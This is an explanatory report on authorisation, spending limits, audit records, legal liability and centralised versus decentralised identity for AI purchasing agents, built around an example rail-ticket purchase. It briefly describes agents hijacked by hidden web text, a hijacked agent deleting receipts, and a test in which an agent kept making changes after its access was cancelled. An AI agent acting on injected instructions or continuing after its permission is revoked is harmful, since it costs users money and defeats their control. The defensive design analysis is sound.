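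Narrow permissions reduce the number of ways an agent can go wrong. Spain's data protection authority advises people to limit what agents can do rather than give them blank cheques, according to Hennis's *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (2026). PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing and payments can merge controls that companies used to keep separate. The same agent might, for example, request a purchase, approve the invoice and pay it.

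A limit on each purchase isn't enough if the agent can make many. If a hijacked agent makes *r* purchases an hour, each up to a cap *c*, and Ana takes *t* hours to stop it, she could lose *c* × *r* × *t*. At €150 per purchase and six purchases an hour, she would lose €2,700 in three hours. A total cap of €300 would limit the loss to €300 however long she took.

The company should check the permission when it sells the ticket, since Ana may have cancelled it after the agent started searching. An immediate receipt also helps by reducing *t*, but it has to go to Ana through a channel the agent doesn't control, because a hijacked agent with access to her email could delete it.

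A delay gives her time to use the receipt. The company could hold the seat for an hour before charging her, or let her cancel for free within half an hour. It would lose some sales when people released seats late, and a reseller could hold every seat on a train for free unless the company limited holds.

Once Ana withdraws the agent's permission, it can't buy another ticket, but she still owns the Wednesday one. To undo the purchase, the company has to take back the ticket and return the money. Being able to undo a purchase may be the most useful protection against a mistake that no earlier check can recognise.

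### Provable Authority and simultaneous payments

*Provable Authority*, the September 2026 design by Blackburn and colleagues, applies such limits to business payments. In their example, Jane, a finance director, lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent can't pass this authority on, and it never gets unrestricted access to the company's bank account. For a $3,800 invoice, the process is:

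1. The agent proposes the payment, and the system calculates a hash of the payer, payee, amount and other details.
2. Ordinary software checks Jane's permission, the supplier and the limits.
3. The system reserves $3,800 of the monthly budget.
4. It issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within minutes.
5. The payment software calculates the hash again from the instruction it is about to send. If the hashes match, it uses up the credential and pays.

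Step 3 stops simultaneous requests from drawing on the same money, which was also a problem with Ana's shared €150 budget. If *B* is the monthly budget, *S* the amount already spent and *R* the amount reserved, the system accepts a payment *a* only if *a* ≤ *B* − *S* − *R*. It then adds *a* to *R* before it checks another request. If the agent has $5,000 left and proposes two payments of $4,000 at the same moment, the system reserves $4,000 for the first, leaving $1,000, and refuses the second.

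A payment may also time out after the software has sent it. Blackburn and colleagues treat the result as unknown, so the software has to check whether the payment went through before it tries again. Otherwise it might pay the supplier twice.

The agent can also propose payments that it isn't allowed to make. A $50,000 payment to a new supplier needs approval from Jane and a second person, who must both approve the same hash. If someone changes the supplier's bank account after Jane approves, the hash changes and both have to approve again. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's limits for next time.

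To confirm that Jane hasn't cancelled her permission, the system may use a saved copy of the permission's status. The riskier the payment, the more recent that copy must be, and a payment to a new supplier requires a live check.

Blackburn and colleagues describe their own company's product and report no tests of it. They acknowledge that the product can't stop someone from deceiving an authorised person about an invoice, or stop an attacker who controls a legitimate agent while the agent can still use its key. Such an attacker could have the agent pay a false $4,900 invoice from an approved supplier. The design would also let Ana's agent buy the Wednesday ticket, unless her permission ruled out Wednesday or the rules required her approval.

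### What the records need to contain

If Ana complains, someone has to work out which of the three causes was responsible. Asking the agent isn't reliable. Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that an agent will give a confident explanation that is worth very little in a dispute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* recommends logs of what an agent did, when and why, though the "why" deserves the least trust if the agent wrote it.

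A useful record would contain:

- the permission as it stood at the time, with who granted it and any later changes
- the agent, its operator and the key it used
- the exact order, including the dates and refund terms
- the checks the company ran, their results, and how recent its information was
- what the company showed Ana if it asked her to confirm, and what she answered
- the payment, the ticket and any later refund.

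The draft standard *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, August 2026) covers part of this list. A person uses their key to sign a hash of the action, a reference to the rules that applied, a one-time number, the intended recipient and the period of validity. The receipt also includes proof that the approval is in a log, so another company can check it offline. When someone refunds a payment, Provable Authority adds a new entry and leaves the original unchanged.

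These records could prove that Ana's permission covered the Wednesday ticket. They wouldn't show whether she had told the agent about her job, or whether a web page had misled it. An investigator would need her original request and the pages the agent read to find that out, and the operator is more likely than the rail company to have them. The AUDIT proposal could help connect the two sets of records and keep an operator from secretly editing its own.

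### Is Ana bound by the purchase?

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't owe the rail company money or compensate Ana. The question is whether its purchase counts as hers.

In the United States, software can make binding contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (West Virginia Legislature, *Automated transaction*). The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish notes that the Act doesn't define when an action meets that condition.

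The Uniform Act also lets people undo some mistakes. If Ana herself clicked the wrong date on an American rail site that gave her no chance to correct it, she could cancel the purchase, provided she notified the company promptly, returned the ticket and had not benefited from it. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this right extends to purchases by a customer's AI agent. The Act's wording is narrower, since it covers an individual's error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. Its official comment leaves errors by the software to the contract and the ordinary law of mistake. Ana would therefore have a weaker case if her own agent had picked the wrong date.

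The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) that countries can adopt, takes a similar approach. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom an automated system's action is attributed. Otherwise, it is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, and an unexpected result doesn't by itself change this. A separate article covers unexpected actions, and the model law leaves other legal consequences to existing law.

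The EU has less specific rules. Otsuka and colleagues note that its AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced model rules for AI assistants that make consumer contracts, but these are proposals from a private body. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) describe their May text of the institute's terms for contracts between businesses as an unapproved working draft. For now, whether Ana is bound depends mainly on national contract law.

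Apparent authority may also matter. According to FindLaw's *Legal Issues in Contracting on the Internet*, an agent can bind someone whose own conduct made it reasonable for others to believe that the agent was acting for them. Ana signed a permission for any day that week, so the rail company could reasonably rely on it, even if she had privately told the agent to avoid Wednesday. The company's argument would be much weaker if it knew about that instruction or had itself misled the agent. Courts developed the principle for human agents and may not apply it to software in the same way.

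### What courts and regulators have decided

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two decisions on related questions. A 2024 Canadian decision rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court considered a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The court let the claim proceed but didn't decide who was right.

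In both cases, a business or its supplier used the AI system, whereas Ana is a customer with her own agent. The Amazon ruling did involve customers' agents, but it was about access to a website, not who pays for a bad purchase. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, accusing it of developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. None of these cases settles who should pay for Ana's ticket. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents.

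Regulators have mostly stressed that existing duties still apply. Four UK regulators, including the FCA, took this position in a letter to ministers on 16 November, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026). Neely reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended eight days later that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks they give to agents. Neither the letter nor the recommendation sets out how a customer, an AI company and a seller should share a loss.

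### Who should bear the loss?

The case for making Ana pay is that she chose to use an agent and set its limits. If she could reject any valid purchase she later disliked, the rail company would have little reason to accept her signed permission. But she can't inspect the agent's software or protect it from prompt injection.

The operator can do both, at least in part, and it can spread the cost across purchases. If one €138 purchase in 500 went wrong, refunding them all would cost about 28 cents per purchase. One of the European principles for automated decisions presented by Rodriguez de las Heras (2025) is to allocate risks to the operator. In the United States, a draft bill summarised in *AI AGENT Act* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, would require agents with access to sensitive accounts to protect their users in a "fiduciary-like manner", much as a trustee must.

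Operators often try to avoid this responsibility through their contracts, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all of it on the user. A stricter option is to make whoever deploys an agent pay even if they weren't careless. Blycha and colleagues consider this an open question and warn that it could discourage people from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The rule would also have to define clearly who "deploys" an agent, since that could be Ana or the company that runs hers.

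The rail company has the best control over the sale itself. It should bear the loss if it ignored her limit or misdescribed the fare, but it couldn't have known about her job. A reasonable division would therefore depend on the cause:

| What went wrong | Who should normally pay | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana never mentioned Wednesday | Ana, unless the agent should clearly have asked | Her original request |
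| The agent ignored what she told it | Operator | Her request and the permission the agent drafted |
| Hidden text on another website misled the agent | Operator, which could try to recover the money from the attacker | The pages the agent read |
| The rail company misdescribed the fare | Rail company | The fare page as the agent saw it |
| The company sold a ticket outside her permission | Rail company | The permission and the order |

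For a €138 ticket, finding out what went wrong could easily cost more than the loss. An operator could instead refund small mistakes automatically and investigate only large or repeated claims. Some customers would blame the agent after changing their own plans, so the operator would probably have to limit how many refunds each person could get.

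## How do centralised and decentralised approaches compare?

In an ordinary purchase, Ana would hardly notice whether her login provider issued her agent's permission or she signed it with her own key. Either way, the rail company gets a signed €150 limit, so it can accept the €138 ticket and refuse one for €180.

| | With a login provider | With Ana's own key |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives permission | She signs in with the provider and agrees to the terms | Her wallet shows her the terms, and she approves them |
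| Who signs the permission | The provider | Her phone |
| Her agent hands over to a booking agent | The provider issues a narrower token | Her agent signs a narrower permission |
| Why the rail company believes it | It trusts the provider to have identified Ana | It already knows her key, or trusts an issuer, such as her bank, that vouches for it |

The choice matters more when Ana changes her mind, loses her phone, tries an unfamiliar seller or has an account closed.

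### Ana cancels after five minutes

Suppose Ana gives permission at 11:00 and cancels it at 11:05. If she uses a login provider, her agent might hold a token valid until noon. If the rail company checks only the signature and expiry time, the agent can still buy a ticket for another 55 minutes. A permission that Ana signs herself might last 24 hours, so a company that never checked for cancellations could accept it until the next morning. A company that kept a copy of her status list would find out when it next updated that copy. In both cases, a live check just before the sale is the fastest way to detect the cancellation.

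The provider can also send the company a cancellation notice. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when such a notice is received but not passed on. They used Keycloak, an open-source login server, and eight gateways that controlled an agent's access to files and a database. Two receivers each passed cancellations on to four gateways. In 30 rounds, the researchers cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver confirmed each time that it had received and stored the cancellation, but of the 225 calls in total, the 112 sent to its gateways all got through. No calls got through when the connection worked.

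The 112 calls show that a delivery receipt is poor evidence that an agent has lost its access. They don't show how often cancellation fails in practice, because the researchers decided beforehand which calls would go to which gateways. In another test, an AI agent chose its own next steps after a cancellation that had reached only the receivers. It made 344 more calls, which made 145 changes to files or data.

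Signing with her own key wouldn't solve this for Ana, because no protocol can get a message to a gateway that is cut off. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a system in which people publish signed permissions and cancellations on relays, which are servers that store and forward messages. A cancellation typically appeared on all three test relays within 337 milliseconds, but these ran on a local network. A seller would also still have to look up the cancellation before accepting an order.

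### Ana loses her phone

A login provider can let Ana back into her account from another device and cancel the tokens of every agent she authorised. The rail company doesn't have to do anything, because the provider keeps using the same identifier for her. But a thief who gets through the provider's recovery process by posing as Ana gets the same control.

If Ana uses her own key, she has to prepare before she loses it. NostrAgent includes a method called pre-rotation:

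1. Ana creates two key pairs. She uses one and stores the other somewhere safe.
2. She publishes her current public key together with a hash of the spare one.
3. After losing her phone, she publishes the spare public key and a statement signed with its private key.
4. Anyone can hash the spare public key and confirm that it matches the hash from step 2.

A thief who has only the phone can't replace Ana's key. When Ana replaces it, the old key keeps working by default for up to an hour while the change spreads. She also has to issue new permissions to her agents, because those signed with the old key stop working. This is inconvenient but sensible, since the thief might have signed some of them. If the thief gets both keys, Ana can't recover the identity.

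### The seller has never dealt with Ana's provider

The rail company has no reason to accept a token from an unfamiliar login provider. The company and the provider would first have to establish trust, or Ana would have to open an account with the company. Prakash considers this need for prior agreements one of OAuth's main limitations for agents.

If Ana uses her own key, the company needs an issuer it trusts, such as her bank, to vouch for the key. If the company doesn't recognise any of her issuers, it is no better off than if she had logged in through a provider it didn't know.

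Agreements between individual companies don't scale well. If 200 sellers each had to approve 50 issuers, they would have to make 10,000 decisions. A shared list of trusted issuers would reduce this to 50 checks by whoever ran the list. But sellers could also share a list of login providers, so this advantage comes from the list rather than from Ana holding her own key.

### Someone closes Ana's account

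If Ana's login provider closes her account, her agent can't get new tokens and its current one soon expires. She may also lose access to every service where she signs in only through that provider. Opening an account with another provider doesn't fix this immediately, because the new provider's identifier for her won't match the one the rail company has on file. She would have to convince each company that she is the same customer.

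No single company can disable a key that Ana holds herself. Her bank could cancel the credential it issued for that key, but she could still use one from the state if the seller accepts it. Each seller can also refuse her as a customer. If only her bank's credential is widely accepted, the bank has much the same power as a login provider.

The ability to shut someone out everywhere is sometimes useful. If a thief has taken over Ana's account, her login provider can, with one decision, stop the thief at every service that checks with it. If Ana uses her own key instead and it is stolen, each seller has to find out about the theft separately.

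### Comparing the two on other criteria

| Criterion | Login provider | Ana's own key |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse service | The provider, across many services, and each seller | Each seller, and each issuer for its own credentials |
| What others learn | The provider can see which services her agents use | No provider has to see every use, but sellers can link uses of the same key |
| Cancellation | Immediate with a live check, otherwise when the token expires | Immediate with a live check, otherwise when the seller updates its list or the permission expires |
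| Recovery | The provider can restore access | Ana needs a spare key or another arrangement made in advance |
| Agents from several companies | Their providers need to trust each other | The seller can check each step if it trusts Ana's key |
| Outages | The agent can't get new tokens while the provider is down | Signatures still work, but cancellation checks may fail |
| Cost to the seller | Low if it already supports standard logins | New software, and decisions about which issuers to trust |
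| Adoption | Widespread for ordinary logins, patchy for agents | Limited |

**Agents from several companies.** Checking a whole chain of delegation is useful only if the seller's software applies the right rules. NostrAgent treats an empty list of permitted resources as no restriction, and compares each step only with the one before it. Suppose Ana allows purchases only from Example Rail, and her agent leaves the list of sellers empty when it passes the task to a booking agent. The booking agent could then authorise another agent to buy from a different company, and every comparison would succeed. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge this problem and advise filling in the restrictions at every step.

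**Outages.** Keeping copies on several relays can protect Ana if one fails. If three relays each have a 99% chance of keeping a record and fail independently, the chance of losing every copy is one in a million. Real relays may be much less reliable. In NostrAgent's only test on the public internet, two of five relays were unreachable. Relays also don't synchronise, so a seller could consult one that never received Ana's cancellation.

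MacGuire notes that sellers need new software to accept holder-kept credentials, and that it must look up keys, validate credentials and interpret several formats. Prakash, who designed an alternative to OAuth, still recommends OAuth for people logging in to a service within one organisation's systems.

**Adoption.** OAuth is popular, but many agents still lack proper permissions. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are often long passwords for software. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that connect AI models to tools through MCP. None of the servers required authentication. Either a login provider or holder-kept credentials would improve on what many organisations have now.

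### What an agent's requests reveal

A permission can reveal more about Ana than her purchase does. The €138 ticket shows where and when she is travelling. The permission also shows that she would have paid €150, could have travelled on other days and was happy to let software choose. Flanagan warned in December 2026 that agents' requests may expose what people are trying to do, the constraints they face and which decisions they will delegate. People might use agents because a disability makes websites hard to use, or because they want to look for new work without their current clients finding out.

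These details become more revealing when someone can link them. Suppose Ana's agents also book a hotel near a cancer clinic in Barcelona and ask an insurer about cover for treatment. The rail company sees a short trip, the hotel sees a guest, and the insurer sees a question about a policy. If all three receive the same identifier and combine their records, they can guess why she is travelling.

A login provider can prevent this kind of matching by giving Ana a different identifier at each company. But the provider can still follow her agents from one service to another. If it puts detailed limits in their tokens, it also learns what she wants to buy, and if companies ask it to confirm every token, it learns when the agents use them.

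Using her own key removes that central observer but can help sellers match their records about her, so decentralised identity is not automatically more private. If every permission names did:web:ana.example, the rail company, hotel and insurer all receive the same identifier for her. A login provider could instead give each company a different one.

Subramanian and Sengupta address this in their example of a trip to Paris by using new keys for the hotel, so the hotel can't use them to connect the guest to the flight booking. Their system also generates a different proof each time someone presents a credential. Otherwise, two sellers could match the issuer's signature even if every other identifier had changed. Ana's agent also needs separate keys, because reusing one public key would link her purchases.

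Separate keys don't protect privacy if the system publishes the connections between them. NostrAgent publishes which agents vouch for each other so that anyone can calculate how far to trust them. Larsen and Moghaddam rate the resulting privacy risk at four out of five, even with their protections. A login provider would hide these relationships from the public but could still see them itself.

### Where selective disclosure helps and where it fails

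With selective disclosure, Ana shows only the facts that a seller needs, such as her student status. The rail company learns much less about her if it would otherwise have asked for a copy of her student card.

But a few ordinary facts can identify someone. Suppose the company has a million customers and 3% of them, or 30,000, are students. If one in 1,000 of those students lives in Ana's town, 30 remain. If one in 30 of them is over 40, only one person fits all three facts. Subramanian and Sengupta point out that cryptography can't prevent this, because the seller identifies the person from the facts themselves. They recommend disclosing as little as possible and checking how distinctive a combination of facts is.

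A seller could also ask for one fact today and another next week. Each request might look harmless, but the answers together could identify Ana. Limiting the number of requests helps. Asking her to approve each one also helps, though she may approve them without thinking if there are many.

Other details of the purchase can also link the traveller's activity across companies. The ticket may need her name, and she may give the hotel the same email address or payment card she used for the ticket. Using a new key for each company doesn't change these details, so private identifiers are much more useful for searching timetables than for buying a named ticket.

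The company can often avoid the problem by asking for less information. Flanagan notes that proving an agent's authority doesn't necessarily require identifying the person who granted it. To sell an ordinary ticket, the company may need only a valid permission and a payment it can rely on. But if a dispute arises later, someone has to be able to connect the permission to Ana, so complete anonymity would make it harder for her to get a refund.

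### Combining the two

Even if Ana holds her own credentials, she depends on the institutions that issue them. Companies may also want central control over their own agents. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID, which sells credential and wallet software, recommends storing an agent's permissions in its wallet but having the agent's owner manage the keys centrally. The agent can then carry its credentials to other companies, and its owner can still replace or cancel them.

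Login providers can offer some of the same portability. The xChk service that MacGuire develops would work like this for Ana:

1. She adds several kinds of evidence to her account, such as a passport check, a passkey and her employer's login.
2. When she signs in to the rail company's site, she chooses which kinds of evidence to share.
3. The provider puts them in a standard login token, with an identifier that is different for each company.
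4. The rail company decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

By default, the company also has to prove that it controls its web domain before xChk will release Ana's evidence. But Ana still depends on the provider for her account and tokens. The service is live, though MacGuire documents only one outside website that uses it for logins. Its login tokens describe people, while agents use separate API keys, so the service doesn't yet give a seller one token that identifies Ana and shows what her agent may do.

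Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* combines the two approaches. An organisation would use OAuth and its existing login system internally, and its agents would carry verifiable credentials when dealing with other organisations. If Ana were travelling for work, her employer's login system could let an agent read her calendar and travel budget. The employer would then sign a credential allowing the agent to buy one ticket, and the rail company could check it without joining the employer's login system. If Ana left her job, the employer could remove the agent's internal access and cancel its outside credentials.

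This division is sensible because it uses central control where one organisation is already in charge. The rail company still needs to trust the employer's key and check for cancellations.

The organisations behind the two approaches also overlap. According to *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*, the OpenID Foundation, which developed OpenID Connect, also worked with US states, banks and technology platforms on mobile driving licences, which people keep on their phones.

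### The case for each approach

Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity-software company WSO2, argues that the industry has spent twenty years making login and permission systems secure and should build on them. Every agent would have its own identity and a named owner. When a company retired an agent, the system would also remove the identities and permissions of any agents created under it. This is a strong argument for businesses, which often struggle to track what their software can access.

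Critics reply that this control weakens at the organisation's boundary. The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests it can fail even earlier if a cancellation doesn't reach every gateway. Central control also gives the provider a lot of information and the power to exclude people. An employee may reasonably accept that at work, but Ana has more to lose if one company controls access to her personal accounts.

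Larsen and Moghaddam argue that splitting identity, permissions, reputation and payments between separate systems causes failures. For example, replacing a key in one system can leave outdated permissions in another. Their design uses the same key for all four, and sellers can check signatures without contacting a central provider. However, a thief who takes this key can misuse all four functions until the owner replaces it. Using one key everywhere also conflicts with using separate keys to protect privacy.

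How often a person has to approve an agent's access depends on the permission they give, whichever system signs it. SpruceID objects that OAuth creates friction if a person has to approve a new connection each time an agent interacts with a service, and would rather give agents specific permissions in advance. But OAuth can also let an agent renew its access without asking the person again, and a wallet that asked them to approve every credential would be just as tiresome.

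### Has anyone tested them against each other?

No one appears to have published an experiment that runs the same agent tasks through centralised and decentralised systems and compares the results. Larsen and Moghaddam compare ten identity systems on seven criteria, but they chose the criteria and assigned the marks themselves. They give NostrAgent full marks on six and acknowledge that they didn't measure it directly against a combination of existing systems. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five agent directories, also without running the same tasks through both kinds of system.

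The choice of criteria strongly affects how systems score. Prakash's system gets full marks on all seven criteria in Prakash's own comparison, where no rival gets full marks on more than four. In the NostrAgent comparison, the version of Prakash's system that uses self-managed keys gets full marks on only three of seven, because Larsen and Moghaddam also look for key replacement, reputation and payment features.

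SpruceID has asked NIST to build a demonstration that compares OAuth with holder-kept credentials on scalability, security and running costs. The agent in the demonstration would work across many outside organisations, such as banks, healthcare providers and government offices. The first phase of NIST's planned project is unlikely to include this comparison, because it will focus on businesses' internal agents.
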